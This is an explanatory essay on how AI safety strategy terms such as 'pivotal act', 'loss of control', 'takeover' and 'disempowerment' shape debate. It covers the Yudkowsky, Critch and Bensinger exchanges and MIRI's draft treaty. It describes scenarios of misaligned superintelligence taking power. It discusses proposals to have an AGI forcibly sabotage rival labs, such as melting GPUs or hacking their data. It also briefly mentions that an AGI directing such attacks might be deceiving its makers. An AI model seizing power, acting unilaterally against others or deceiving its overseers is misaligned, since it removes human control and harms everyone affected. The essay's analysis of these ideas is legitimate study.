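# The vocabulary of AI safety strategy: how its terms shape insider debate and public reception

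## Who uses these words, and what a euphemism can do

AI safety strategy is the study of how people might keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. It developed over the past quarter-century in small nonprofits and on internet forums, and later in AI companies and government offices. The field has its own terms, such as "alignment", "takeover", "loss of control", "pivotal act" and "p(doom)". Some are carefully defined, but others are loose, and people inside and outside the field have complained that the looseness hides something.

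One exchange on the forum LessWrong is typical of the disagreement. A commenter used "pivotal act" to mean having AI systems carry out a few very difficult tasks "for the sake of ending the acute existential risk period". A reader replied that this amounted to imposing one's will on others by physical force, and called it "a global AI-assisted coup". The commenter answered that the acts need not involve physically interfering with anybody, so the two may have been discussing different plans without realizing it.

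### The speakers and their basic ideas

The commenter was summarising the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. By MIRI's own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and within about three years Yudkowsky had come to see such AI as a danger. His blog posts from 2006 onwards led to the creation of LessWrong, where much of the field's vocabulary still first appears. In 2023 the institute shifted its focus to the general public, and its language is now blunt. It calls human extinction "the default outcome" of present AI development, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

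The worry behind that title is that a misaligned superintelligence might take power from humanity and keep it. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. An AI system is misaligned when the goals it pursues don't match the ones its makers intended, and "alignment" is, roughly, the work of preventing that. Because humanity might lose power for good, insiders class misaligned superintelligence as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

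MIRI has little to lose by alarming people. The companies that build the most capable systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have more to lose, because a phrase from one of their employees reaches colleagues, investors, regulators and customers at once. Governments have settled on "loss of control", meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's ability to direct or stop them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026) lists "loss-of-control risk assessment" among its research priorities. The phrase also appears in news coverage of the International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write to inform policymakers without recommending specific policies (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025). The summary in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* reads,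 "The risk of loss of control still exists". On its own, that sentence could refer to a runaway trading program or to the end of human government.

All these speakers watch the Overton window, the range of proposals that are acceptable to voice in politics. In the 1990s, Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, an American think tank, ordered the possible policies on a topic from less free to more free. He observed that only some adjacent policies in that order are politically acceptable at any one time. The Mackinac Center explains that politicians who want to be re-elected can generally back only options inside the window.

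AI insiders use the idea of the Overton window more loosely, to mean whatever a respectable person can say aloud. A commenter on Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a post about drastic AI strategies, sorted plans by whether they contained "non-Overton elements". A participant in another LessWrong discussion, *AI 35 responsible scaling policies*, recalled hearing that the "pragmatists" in AI governance favoured strong regulation and were "just not allowed to say it". The participant thought this was probably wrong, or at least oversold. The claim is also second-hand, but it is a reminder that people with an unwelcome opinion can also keep quiet.

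### Four kinds of wording

A technical term has a definition that lets its users rule things out. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, reserves the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later" and warns against stretching it. It argues that if a funder offers grants for "AI safety", applicants will be tempted to write a manageable paper on driverless lorries and unemployment, then claim that unemployment worsens relations between countries, which makes an arms race in AI harder to prevent. The strict definition excludes such work, as well as curing cancer.

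The definition, though, specifies the size of the effect and leaves the means open. Arbital's candidates include making some humans much more intelligent and preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, which could require a good deal of force. According to the LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, people mostly picked the term up from context and did not read Arbital's entry, so to them it was as vague as any other phrase.

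A euphemism is a milder or vaguer expression that a speaker uses instead of naming the thing directly. Calling the bombing of villages "pacification" is an undisputed example. People disagree about "ending the acute existential risk period", which would be a euphemism if the LessWrong reader was right that it involves physical force.

Plain wording names the act or outcome the speaker has in mind, in terms an outsider understands. "Coup" is a good example because insiders have adopted it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by the research group Forethought, describes, among other scenarios, a chief executive who replaces employees with obedient AI systems and has them build military systems secretly loyal to him. In episode 46 of *AXRP* (2025), a podcast on AI risk, Tom Davidson explained the ordinary military kind: a general orders battalions to seize important buildings and declares victory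 over the radio, and when nobody resists, power has shifted abruptly and illegally. Insiders' attempts at plain wording do not always work as well. A commenter on *The problem with the word alignment* recommended "AInotkilleveryoneism", which is frank about the outcome but needs a second reading.

A loaded label is a name that opponents choose to make a view or its holders look bad. "Doomer", for a person who expects AI to lead to catastrophe, is often used this way.

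The same expression can fall into different categories depending on the facts. "Global AI-assisted coup" is plain wording if the plan involves an abrupt and illegal seizure of power, and a loaded label otherwise. Judging by Davidson's description, one would have to ask who would hold power afterwards and by what authority. The term "pivotal act" does not specify either, so the two people on LessWrong could each be right about the acts they were imagining.

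### Orwell on vague wording

George Orwell made the classic case against political euphemism in *Politics and the English Language* (1946). Governments and their supporters sometimes want to defend acts such as deportations, purges or the dropping of atomic bombs. Orwell wrote that honest arguments for these acts exist, but they are "too brutal for most people to face" and clash with what the parties profess to believe. So the defenders use phrases that name the act without calling up a picture of it. Officials call it "pacification" when soldiers drive villagers from their homes and burn the huts, and "transfer of population" when millions of peasants lose their farms. Orwell imagined a comfortable English professor who cannot bring himself to say that he believes in killing opponents when it gets good results, and instead concedes "a certain curtailment of the right to political opposition".

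Orwell argued that ready-made phrases affect speakers as well as listeners. They save effort, but a writer who relies on them may partly hide his meaning even from himself. Orwell thought the damage was reversible, since mockery by a few journalists had already driven some stale expressions out of use.

In *The Game of the Name*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (1994) disputed the second half of this. He argued that words are not thoughts, because people coin new words and struggle to find the right one, which would be impossible if an idea and its word were the same thing. That is a good reply to the view that language determines thought, but it is less clear that Orwell held that view. He advised writers to get their meaning clear through pictures and sensations before choosing words, which presupposes that thought can run ahead of language, and he was complaining about people who skip that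 step.

Technical terms can also mislead the people who use them. *Danger of suggestive terminology*, by the pseudonymous AI researcher TurnTrout, quotes an old criticism of programmers who label parts of their programs "understand" or "goal". Such labels suggest abilities that nobody has shown the programs to have. They mislead by being too vivid, rather than too bland like Orwell's examples.

Orwell argued from examples he chose himself, and he measured nothing. Most of his examples concern things governments had already done or were doing. People who discuss what to do about superintelligence are mostly weighing options nobody has yet taken, and a vague phrase might let them raise an idea they otherwise couldn't.

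### Why people veil a proposal

Pinker, Nowak and Lee worked out a theory of that possibility in *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), where they asked why people hint when hinting is inefficient and open to misunderstanding. Earlier theories treated conversation as cooperation, but theirs assumes that speaker and listener may also be in conflict.

Their main example is a driver whom a police officer has stopped for running a red light. The driver can say nothing and take the ticket, at cost c₁. He can offer a bribe outright, which costs him only the bribe, c₀, if the officer is corrupt, but leads to an arrest, at the much higher cost c₂, if the officer is honest. Or he can wonder aloud whether they might "take care of it here". A corrupt officer understands and accepts. An honest one also understands, but could not prove the offer in court, and writes the ticket. If q is the share of honest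 officers, the expected costs are:

- silence: c₁
- open bribe: q·c₂ + (1 − q)·c₀
- veiled bribe: q·c₁ + (1 − q)·c₀

Suppose the bribe is $50, the ticket is $200, avoiding arrest is worth $2,000, and half the officers are honest. On average, silence then costs $200, an open bribe $1,025 and a veiled bribe $125. At these prices, an open bribe beats silence only if fewer than about 8% of officers are honest. The veiled bribe beats both whenever some officers are honest and others are not.

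Hinting works in this model because the corrupt officer acts on less direct remarks than the honest one does. The honest officer holds back because some innocent drivers say the same things, and a false arrest would get him into trouble. If both kinds of officer reacted in the same way, with a probability that rose in proportion to the directness of the remark, hinting would never be the best choice, and the driver should either keep silent or offer the bribe outright.

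People also hint when they risk no fine or arrest, as when a diner wants to bribe a head waiter for a table. The diner risks embarrassment, because the bribe presumes a relationship that the waiter may reject. People hint even when everyone can see through it. Pinker and colleagues explain this through common knowledge, the state in which each person knows a thing, knows that the others know it, knows that they know he knows it, and so on. A man who invites a friend up to see his etchings and is refused can remain her friend, because neither is quite sure what the other has understood. If he had asked for sex outright, they could not keep up the pretence. An eavesdropper can also interpret a plain statement without the context, and people can pass it intact along a chain of gossip.

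This might apply to a strategist with a drastic proposal. Some listeners would take it up and others would denounce it, and a mild term lets the first group respond while giving the second little to quote. But the theory only partly supports defenders of mild wording. The driver's hint is clear to a corrupt officer, but it works by keeping an honest one from acting on it. If "pivotal act" does the same job, it lets sympathisers talk frankly because it keeps others from acting on what they suspect.

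The theory also implies that people who fully share a goal, and are sure that nobody else is listening, should speak plainly. If insiders still use the mild term in private, they must either distrust one another or have some other reason. One possible reason is that listeners welcome the vagueness. An earlier paper by Pinker ends with the paradox of "rational ignorance", in which people sometimes choose not to know something that bears on their own interests.

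The 2008 paper is theoretical. It predicts, for instance, that drivers will hint more or less openly depending on how many officers are honest, and leaves the testing to laboratory studies like those discussed later.

### The euphemism treadmill

Even a successful euphemism may not last. In his 1994 article, Pinker described what he called the euphemism treadmill, in which people invent a polite word for something distasteful, the word comes to seem distasteful too, and they need another. "Water closet" gave way to "toilet", then to "bathroom", "rest room" and "lavatory". Sharon Henderson Taylor had already written of a "euphemism cycle" in 1974, according to Wiktionary's entry for *euphemism treadmill*.

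The harshest examples come from medicine. According to Cambridge University Press' *Ableist language and the euphemism treadmill* (2020), doctors once used "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" to classify levels of intelligence, and "moron" was itself a replacement for "simpleton" and "feebleminded". According to Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for How Our Language Evolves*, an American association in this field had dropped "idiotic" and "feebleminded" from its name by 1933, then changed its name twice more, taking its present one in 2007.

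Pinker concluded that "concepts, not words, are in charge". The linguist John McWhorter accepts the pattern but, in a passage reproduced in Language Hat's *McWhorter on the euphemism treadmill*, calls it inevitable and healthy, because opinion changes more slowly than words do and keeps catching up with the new ones. On either view, a new name helps for a while. How long probably depends on what people dislike. If they object to the act itself, they will come to dislike the new name too, but a change of name might do lasting good if they object to associations that the old word happened to carry.

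However, researchers sometimes replace a term that nobody has taken offence at, so a series of name changes is not always a euphemism treadmill. Arbital records that they gave up "pivotal event", which had covered both good and bad outcomes, because they wanted a crisp way to talk about the good ones.

### The candour claim and the concealment claim

These arguments support two rival accounts of the field's vocabulary. The candour claim is that mild or technical wording lets people discuss options they could not otherwise raise. The concealment claim is that it hides what is at stake from listeners, or from the speakers themselves. A LessWrong reader who says "coup" where others say "pivotal act" is making the concealment claim. *Don't call it AI alignment*, a post on a related forum, makes it too, arguing that "alignment" misleads people about a problem better described as keeping AI from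 killing everyone.

The claims lead to different expectations about who uses mild wording and when. If it serves candour, it should be most common among people who have something to lose by speaking plainly, such as company staff and officials, and they should drop it in private. If it serves concealment, it should be most common where someone needs the consent of people who would bear the risk. If speakers have deceived themselves, they should use it in private too.

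The two claims differ most in how much detail they lead us to expect. If a term opens up discussion, the people who use it should eventually specify who would act, against whom, by what means, and what could go wrong. If the term conceals, those details will stay missing for years, and insiders who use the same word will turn out, when pressed, to have meant different things.

Outsiders' understanding is a weaker test of the concealment claim, which predicts that they will underrate the stakes and judge the mild wording more kindly than the plain wording. A euphemism that protected honest discussion among insiders would also mislead outsiders, at least those who did not ask what it meant. A better sign is whether an outsider who does ask gets a straight answer.

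The candour and concealment claims also predict different reactions when somebody openly uses the plain version. If the candour claim is right, insiders learn nothing new, but the speaker loses standing or a job, or the discussion stops, which is what the mild wording was meant to prevent. If the concealment claim is right, some insiders who had used the term comfortably should be surprised to find that they do not support what it named, and would withdraw their backing or demand a different plan.

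## "Pivotal act": a technical term for a drastic intervention

Yudkowsky wrote up "pivotal act" on Arbital in 2015, but the term caught on slowly. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* reports that its author first heard people discuss it in 2020. The term spread quickly after MIRI released a series of debates about AI risk in 2021.

A pivotal act is an action big enough to stop careless AI developers from destroying humanity after a careful one has succeeded. Suppose a careful company builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, and makes it safe. Its competitors are close behind and less careful. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on why he expects catastrophe, Yudkowsky guessed that within two years of the first group becoming able to destroy the world, five more would be able to. On this argument, the careful company's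 success only delays human extinction unless somebody uses the extra time to stop the others.

### What counts as pivotal

By definition, a pivotal act must make a large positive difference "a billion years later". Yudkowsky called the term "guarded" because he expected people to stretch it. They might, for example, defend a disappointing project as still "relevant" through some longer chain of causes.

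In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI can build molecular machines but cannot model human minds in any detail. Its operators have it build a device for scanning human brains and running them as software. They scan fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives each researcher more than 800 years in a month to work on making AI safe. Yudkowsky counted the scanning as pivotal even though the researchers might still fail, because they had been racing the rest of the world at equal speed and would now have almost unlimited time to check their work.

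Another example is preventing any hostile superintelligence from arising. An older version of the entry added that, in the nice case, this would be temporary and would cause "only acceptable amounts of collateral damage". "Collateral damage" is a familiar military euphemism, and the entry did not explain who would decide how much was acceptable.

Yudkowsky's main example of something that is not a pivotal act is an AI in a very tight box that can only output proofs of theorems its operators chose in advance. A simple program checks each proof and then discards it, so the operators learn only that the theorem is true. Such an AI would greatly help mathematics, which is useful in safety research, but Yudkowsky knew of no theorem whose truth would stop another company from building an unsafe AI. The boxed AI would be one of many contributors to mathematical progress, which is one of many contributors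 to safety, whereas the fifty scanned researchers would be the only ones of their kind.

He also compared the future to a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences. Red aces are good and black aces are fatal, and people keep dealing until an ace turns up. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal.

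Until late 2021 the term also covered disasters, and the first item on Arbital's list of pivotal events was a misaligned AI taking over the universe. Rob Bensinger of MIRI complained that this made it hard to answer simple questions, such as how difficult pivotal acts tended to be, because destroying the world looked far easier than saving it. In conversation, people usually used the term for saving the world. Yudkowsky had suggested "pivotal achievement" for the good kind, but hardly anyone used it. On 16 November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, Bensinger edited the entry so that "pivotal act" referred only to good outcomes. The bad ones became "existential catastrophes", and the two together became "astronomically significant events".

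The edit removed Bensinger's confusion, but it also made pivotal acts harder to argue against. Under the new definition, an attempt that fails, or that leaves everyone under a permanent tyranny, is not a pivotal act. Calling a plan a pivotal act therefore assumes that it will turn out well, much as calling an untested drug a cure assumes that it works. People who object to pivotal acts are nearly always objecting to attempts, for which the field has no separate word.

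The guard against loose use did not work very well either. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* complains that people were using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. In the comments, Bensinger replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a second plan for turning the extra years into lasting safety. The post's author answered that these people had no second plan and had reacted as if the requirement was new to them when the author raised it in person. This is a small piece of evidence for the version of the concealment claim in which speakers mislead themselves, because these insiders were using a defined term without noticing that their plans lacked half of what it required.

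Another LessWrong reader gave up on Arbital's entry after a few paragraphs. The entry calls stretching the term's meaning an unusually strong discourtesy, and the reader objected that declaring something rude doesn't make it so. The reader also suspected that the "researchers" whose usage the entry describes were about half a dozen people in MIRI's office. The post's author thought this was an overreaction to a draft textbook entry that Yudkowsky had never prepared for a wider audience. Still, keeping the term's meaning narrow depends on other people's cooperation, and most of them had never seen the request not to stretch it.

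### "Melt all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to build self-replicating microscopic machines that spread through the open air, melt every GPU in the world and do nothing else. GPUs are the chips on which companies train and run most advanced AI.

He does not recommend it, because the machines would have to work safely in a hugely complicated environment and he thought other acts would be easier to get right. But he also wrote that no act powerful enough to qualify lies inside the Overton window of politics, or possibly even that of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety. That included the act he had in mind, so he named a different one that needed about the same power and would cause about the same outrage. He could then answer anyone who said "How dare you?!" by saying he was not planning to do it.

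*AGI Ruin* explains why Yudkowsky could honestly deny advocating burning all GPUs. It describes that act as a mild overestimate of what would be needed. If it weren't an overestimate, it would be the smallest sufficient act and therefore the correct one, and he could no longer disown it.

Yudkowsky also uses the example to test proposals for making AI safe, many of which work only on weak systems. He asks whether a proposal would work on a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs. If not, it does not help with the problem he is worried about. He concluded that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning pivotal acts that an AI could carry out while being too weak to be dangerous. He argues that if something that weak could prevent everyone else from building AGI, people could already do it without AI, and nobody has found a way.

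One reader could not see how the denial would calm anyone. Burning all GPUs would be an act of war, the reader argued, and Yudkowsky was telling people not to worry because he only favoured something similarly extreme. "Has this reassured a single concerned person, ever?" the reader asked. Another reader answered that it reassured them, because the indirection made clear that the discussion was theoretical.

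Unlike most euphemisms, melting GPUs is about as alarming as the plan it stands in for, and Yudkowsky openly admits that it is a stand-in. Listeners learn that the real plan would be drastic, that it would shock ordinary politics, and that he is withholding the details. That is much more candid than "ending the acute existential risk period". But because listeners don't learn what the plan is, nobody can check whether it would work or who would get hurt, and anyone who criticises melting GPUs can be told that it is not the proposal.

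The deniability resembles that of the veiled bribes Pinker and colleagues described. A sympathetic listener can take the example as a serious guide to what AGI's builders must do, while a hostile listener can only quote a statement the speaker has already disowned.

### Critch's case against intending one

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticized one kind of pivotal act, in which the team that builds AGI forcibly shuts down all the other teams. By force he meant methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. The team might hack into its competitors' computers and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, or generate media campaigns to get them closed down by law. It could also demonstrate one of these powers and tell the others to stop "or else".

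He had heard the same argument for this from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepted the first two steps, except that he wanted to change "the group allows" to "the world allows" in the second. He rejected the conclusion because it assumes that the group must do everything itself. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other startling abilities first. It can show them to influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible, and those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

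Some readers thought Critch had misdiagnosed the disagreement. One wrote that supporters of pivotal acts had considered asking governments for help and expected it to fail. For someone in that position, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another commenter dared Critch to arrange government help himself, or to start with the much easier job of banning gain-of-function research, in which scientists may make viruses more dangerous. This objection seems right but incomplete. The three-step argument is invalid as Critch wrote it, but its supporters can repair it by adding that outsiders won't act in time. Whether outsiders will is a factual question, and neither side had much evidence about it in April 2022.

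Critch's other argument does not depend on the answer. He asked how an organisation is affected by intending, perhaps for years, to carry out such an act, even if it never gets the chance.

An organisation planning a pivotal act has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. They will distrust other institutions, which will then avoid working with them. As the organisation grows and its members no longer all know each other, a new employee with unusual opinions starts to look like someone who might betray the plan. If the team obtains a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves, which makes rash decisions likely. Some employees also leave and talk, so rival companies learn that this one is prepared to invade their property. Fearing for their safety, those companies race harder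 and take more risks.

Critch offered no cases to support these predictions about organisations. The predictions also imply that a discreet name can do only limited good, because the employees of such a company who would tell its rivals would know what "pivotal act" meant.

Critch agreed that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He called this Idea A, for "alright". Idea B, for "bad", was that AGI companies should be the ones planning to build such tools. An AGI that directs an attack on other people's property might be deceiving its makers, and the attack would be frightening even if it weren't.

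Critch also wanted to reduce what he called "ambiguous joking". At social events he had repeatedly heard people say that some AI company should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI. When he pressed them, many said that of course they didn't mean it, and some probably didn't. But at least a dozen said that of course AI companies should do it, by force, because otherwise nobody would. An outsider who heard the remark could not have told which group the speaker belonged to. Such jokes let people raise a drastic option, as the candour claim predicts, but they lead to little discussion of it because many speakers back down when anyone takes the idea seriously.

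A reader also objected to Critch's own use of "legitimate" to describe global regulation, arguing that the word blends complaints that should stay separate. Calling a COVID test "not legitimate", for instance, suggests both that it doesn't work and that the regulator hasn't approved it. Critch called this his favourite feedback and changed the phrase to "global regulatory efforts from a broader base of consensual actors". The new phrase is clumsier, but it shows what he thought made the regulation acceptable.

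### Acts and processes

In a June 2022 follow-up, Critch accepted that humanity needs to change course drastically. He also agreed with Yudkowsky that no single act could be both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work. He therefore argued against looking for one, and proposed that many people and institutions could together bring about a "pivotal outcome" through a "pivotal process".

His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet would become far more secure and a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters would physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a process if some states and companies designed the emitters and others installed them in their own territories.

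Critch thought a process would be safer because it changes the world piece by piece. He also thought it would be easier in some ways, since the people involved wouldn't keep alarming everyone else, and no company would have to fill its staff with people willing to violate others' boundaries. A chief executive with such employees would have to worry that one of them might steal a copy of the AGI and use it against the company. Critch conceded that a process requires solving a great many coordination problems, and he did not predict that humanity would succeed.

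Yudkowsky responded by asking how much more secure Critch meant, what violence would be inflicted on countries that refused to have their computers monitored, and whether AI drones would kill the leaders who resisted, so as to spare civilians. He also asked about "the world global dictatorship" running the emitters. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary". A plan sounds less scary when its author leaves the steps vague. He cited Orwell's essay on political language and concluded that nobody could tell whether Critch had a less scary proposal until Critch made a less vague one.

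"World global dictatorship" is a loaded label. Critch had described several states and companies acting separately, which does not require a dictator. The question about countries that refuse is harder to dismiss, because a network that protects the world from rogue AI has to cover those countries too, and Critch's post does not explain how it would.

A commenter with a background in hardware made the same point more concretely. As far as they knew, non-nuclear pulse weapons still work by setting off an explosive charge, so a network that fires them at suspicious computers is in effect a network of missiles with small warheads. Put that way, they observed, the proposal "has a different tone". It also raises new questions about how often the system may fire by mistake, and what it should do if it is in the United States and the suspicious computer is in China.

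In this exchange, a reader replaced a mild description with a plainer one and immediately found problems that the mild one had hidden. This supports the concealment claim and counts against the person arguing for the gentler plan. But Yudkowsky's demand applies equally to the act he had in mind, which he had declined to name.

People could debate whether a pivotal act would work only when someone named the method. A long comment under Critch's first post went through the suggested kinds of sabotage one at a time. It took Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, as a benchmark. Two governments probably built Stuxnet, for a single known target, and by the best estimate it destroyed about a tenth of the centrifuges. A pivotal act would have to reach every AI project in the world, including those whose computers have no connection to the internet. The commenter also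 doubted plans that relied on microscopic machines, since even ordinary electronic parts took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, and a company building a secret factory would attract attention long before it finished. A superintelligence might find ways around these obstacles.

### Taboos and heroes

Bensinger was happy to add processes to the list of options, but he worried that Critch's posts encouraged people to shun the idea of pivotal acts and anyone who spoke well of it.

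Bensinger argued that even if Critch is right that a pivotal act will probably be unnecessary, one might still be needed. Humanity would then need people who had spent years thinking the options through. If the subject has become disreputable, they won't have done so, and somebody will improvise at the last minute. So even a person with Critch's views should promote processes without stigmatising acts. Bensinger guessed that most people who thought a pivotal act necessary were already unwilling to discuss it. He complained that the field was shading the truth in a way that made AGI sound like business as usual.

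Under the candour claim, this is the danger of leaving discussion unprotected, but Bensinger did not want to protect it with milder words. He wanted people to say what they thought and accept the consequences. His own example of a less destructive act was to run thousands of copies of the best human thinkers at high speed and have them watch the world's AI projects and "locally intervene" before anything dangerous happened. He called this more "surgical" than destroying property on a mass scale. That is plausible, but "locally intervene" does not specify what the watchers would do to a laboratory that ignored them.

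A commenter replied that Bensinger had the taboo backwards, at least on LessWrong, where pivotal acts were close to orthodoxy and people treated proposals to steer more gently as naive. The commenter gave a planned pivotal act about a 2–5% chance of being the solution.

A commenter in the same discussion objected to the term itself, a complaint that also came up under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. The commenter argued that thinking in terms of pivotal acts nudges people towards heroic deeds, which are usually not how anyone makes a complex system safe. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by adding layers of protection at many points, so that one failure does not lead to another. A SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down, but nobody would plan a safety programme around that. The commenter also challenged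 readers to name a single pivotal act from the past three billion years.

Yudkowsky's deck of cards shows how the definition could have this effect. Eighty cards that each raised the share of red aces by one percentage point would take it from 10% to 90%, which he counted as pivotal, yet none would qualify alone. A researcher looking for pivotal acts would therefore reject each one. The restriction that excludes driverless lorries also excludes slow improvements that add up, if there are any.

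Bensinger doubted that there were. He argued that human history contains nothing like AGI, so the rarity of past heroes is weak evidence about whether AGI will require one. A rule of thumb such as "complex problems yield to many small efforts" doesn't help people recognize its exceptions. He thought concrete acts looked harder than gradual processes only because their difficulties were easier to see, and that effective altruists had mostly made the opposite mistake of refusing to be concrete.

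Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that powerful AI could well disempower humanity irreversibly. But he does not accept that a pivotal act by an aligned AI is clearly the only way to stop others from building a dangerous one. Much of this dispute is about how suddenly AI will become dangerous. People who expect a gradual change, with plenty of small accidents along the way, see many chances to improve matters, while those who expect a sudden jump see only one. The word "act" suits the second forecast, and someone who picks up the term from context may adopt that forecast too.

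The post's author was unsure about the whole framework, but thought that people who dislike it should stop using the term rather than weaken its meaning. A reader suggested choosing duller names in future. "Pivotal act" sounds like something a journalist might write, so people assume they understand it, which they wouldn't do with a term like "gigayear benefit".

### From "coup" to treaty

A LessWrong reader restated a plan from one of Bensinger's comments as "a superintelligent weapon system", then called it "a global AI-assisted coup". The reader preferred an agreement among the parties, with less consensual options in reserve if that failed.

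Bensinger answered that the acts he usually thought about involved running human minds as software and using them to build an AI that understood what humanity wants. He said nobody would have to touch anyone else's property if the developers had a long enough lead and the AI could persuade the rest of the world to stop. The AI would be superhumanly good at persuasion but would not use deception or anything resembling mind control. If somebody was about to destroy the world, however, the AI would have to stop them. He also asked how anyone would know that consent had failed before it was too late to try something else.

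Forethought uses "coup" to mean a small group seizing power with the help of AI. So his version differs from a coup mainly in how much it relies on persuasion. A few people would still decide everyone else's future without asking them first. "Weapon system" seems a fair description of the fallback but not of the persuasion.

In the same exchange he said that MIRI had put its basic thoughts about pivotal acts on Arbital but had not tried hard to spread them, because realistic pivotal acts seemed so far outside the Overton window and MIRI was busy with its own research. He thought this had helped to leave the wider community with "very fuzzy models" of the strategic situation, so that people came to regard alignment research as good in itself and lost sight of the concrete plan it was supposed to serve. He warned that his history might be unreliable, since Soares had skimmed it and said it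 did not quite match his own recollection.

Elsewhere Bensinger also blamed the community. He said many of its members believed that several groups would eventually build AGI and that one of them would destroy the world, but for years they avoided the obvious next thought, that somebody would have to prevent this. One reader admitted keeping quiet, partly for fear of giving bad people ideas and partly because they assumed cleverer people were considering it in private. Another partly disagreed with Bensinger, suggesting that many alignment researchers had passed over pivotal acts because they expected AI to develop gradually and saw no need for a single sudden act. But this reader agreed that many other people hadn't thought about how to ensure overall success.

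Bensinger's admission is the best evidence here for the concealment claim, because he liked the concept and worked at the organisation that coined it. But it does not show that the wording was at fault. MIRI published a definition and a list of examples but held back from publicising them. A blunter name might have left people just as confused if the page had been equally obscure.

By the time of the "coup" exchange, Bensinger no longer thought that AI-enabled pivotal acts were the best way forward, and neither did his employer, MIRI. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) wrote that it had changed course during 2023 and now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Until recently, it had placed more hope in "some AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation" because the difficulties of such an agreement had seemed so obvious. That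 phrase presumably includes pivotal acts, and is much milder than "burn all GPUs". MIRI named public communication and policy change as its new top priority in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

MIRI said it made the change because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because policymakers and the public were more receptive than it had expected. It credited the release of ChatGPT, among other things, with shifting the Overton window. Critch had predicted something similar in 2022, when he wrote that startling new abilities would win over outsiders. His prediction has only partly come true, since outsiders have listened but have not yet agreed to stop anything.

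In November 2025 four of MIRI's staff drafted a treaty meant to halt dangerous AI development until it can proceed safely (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The United States and China would sign first. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would prohibit training any AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. As of 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that many. Owners of any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000, would have to move it to a monitored facility.

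If there is credible evidence that a state or company is trying to build superintelligence, Article XII of the treaty also permits signatories to respond with trade restrictions, visa bans, and cyberattacks or military action against the facilities involved. Except in an emergency, they must exhaust the alternatives before attacking. They must also give their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the dangerous work has stopped. A council of the leading signatories reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

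The draft specifies who may attack whom, on what evidence and within what limits, which is far more detail than MIRI ever published about a pivotal act. One would expect this if people had been using the older, vaguer term to work towards a plan they could defend in public. But the plan also changed, and MIRI may be speaking more plainly because it has something more acceptable to propose. States attack each other's facilities under existing law and custom, which would not cover a private company with an army of microscopic machines. The draft still uses a mild collective name, "Protective Actions", for the measures in Article XII, which range from visa bans to military action.

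## "Takeover", "disempowerment" and "rogue AI"

MIRI's treaty, like the pivotal acts MIRI once hoped for, is meant to stop AI systems, or people using them, from gaining decisive power over everyone else. Writers have given that outcome at least five names since 2014. People often treat the names as synonyms, but the names imply different stories about who gets the power and how.

### Five names for losing power

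The oldest of the five, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for an AI system, company or government to dominate the world. Bostrom thought a single project was more likely to get such a lead if AI improved very quickly, because competitors would have no time to catch up. The definition does not require force, since rivals who see they would lose may give in. The term doesn't cover whether the holder uses the advantage or what happens to everyone else. A company that could carry out a pivotal act would have something close to a decisive strategic advantage.

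The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote about "disempowerment" in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He worried that AI systems might seek power their makers never meant them to have, until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost its own. One system or many might do this, quickly or slowly, with or without violence. The word "disempowerment" describes only what happens to humans and omits the act of taking power.

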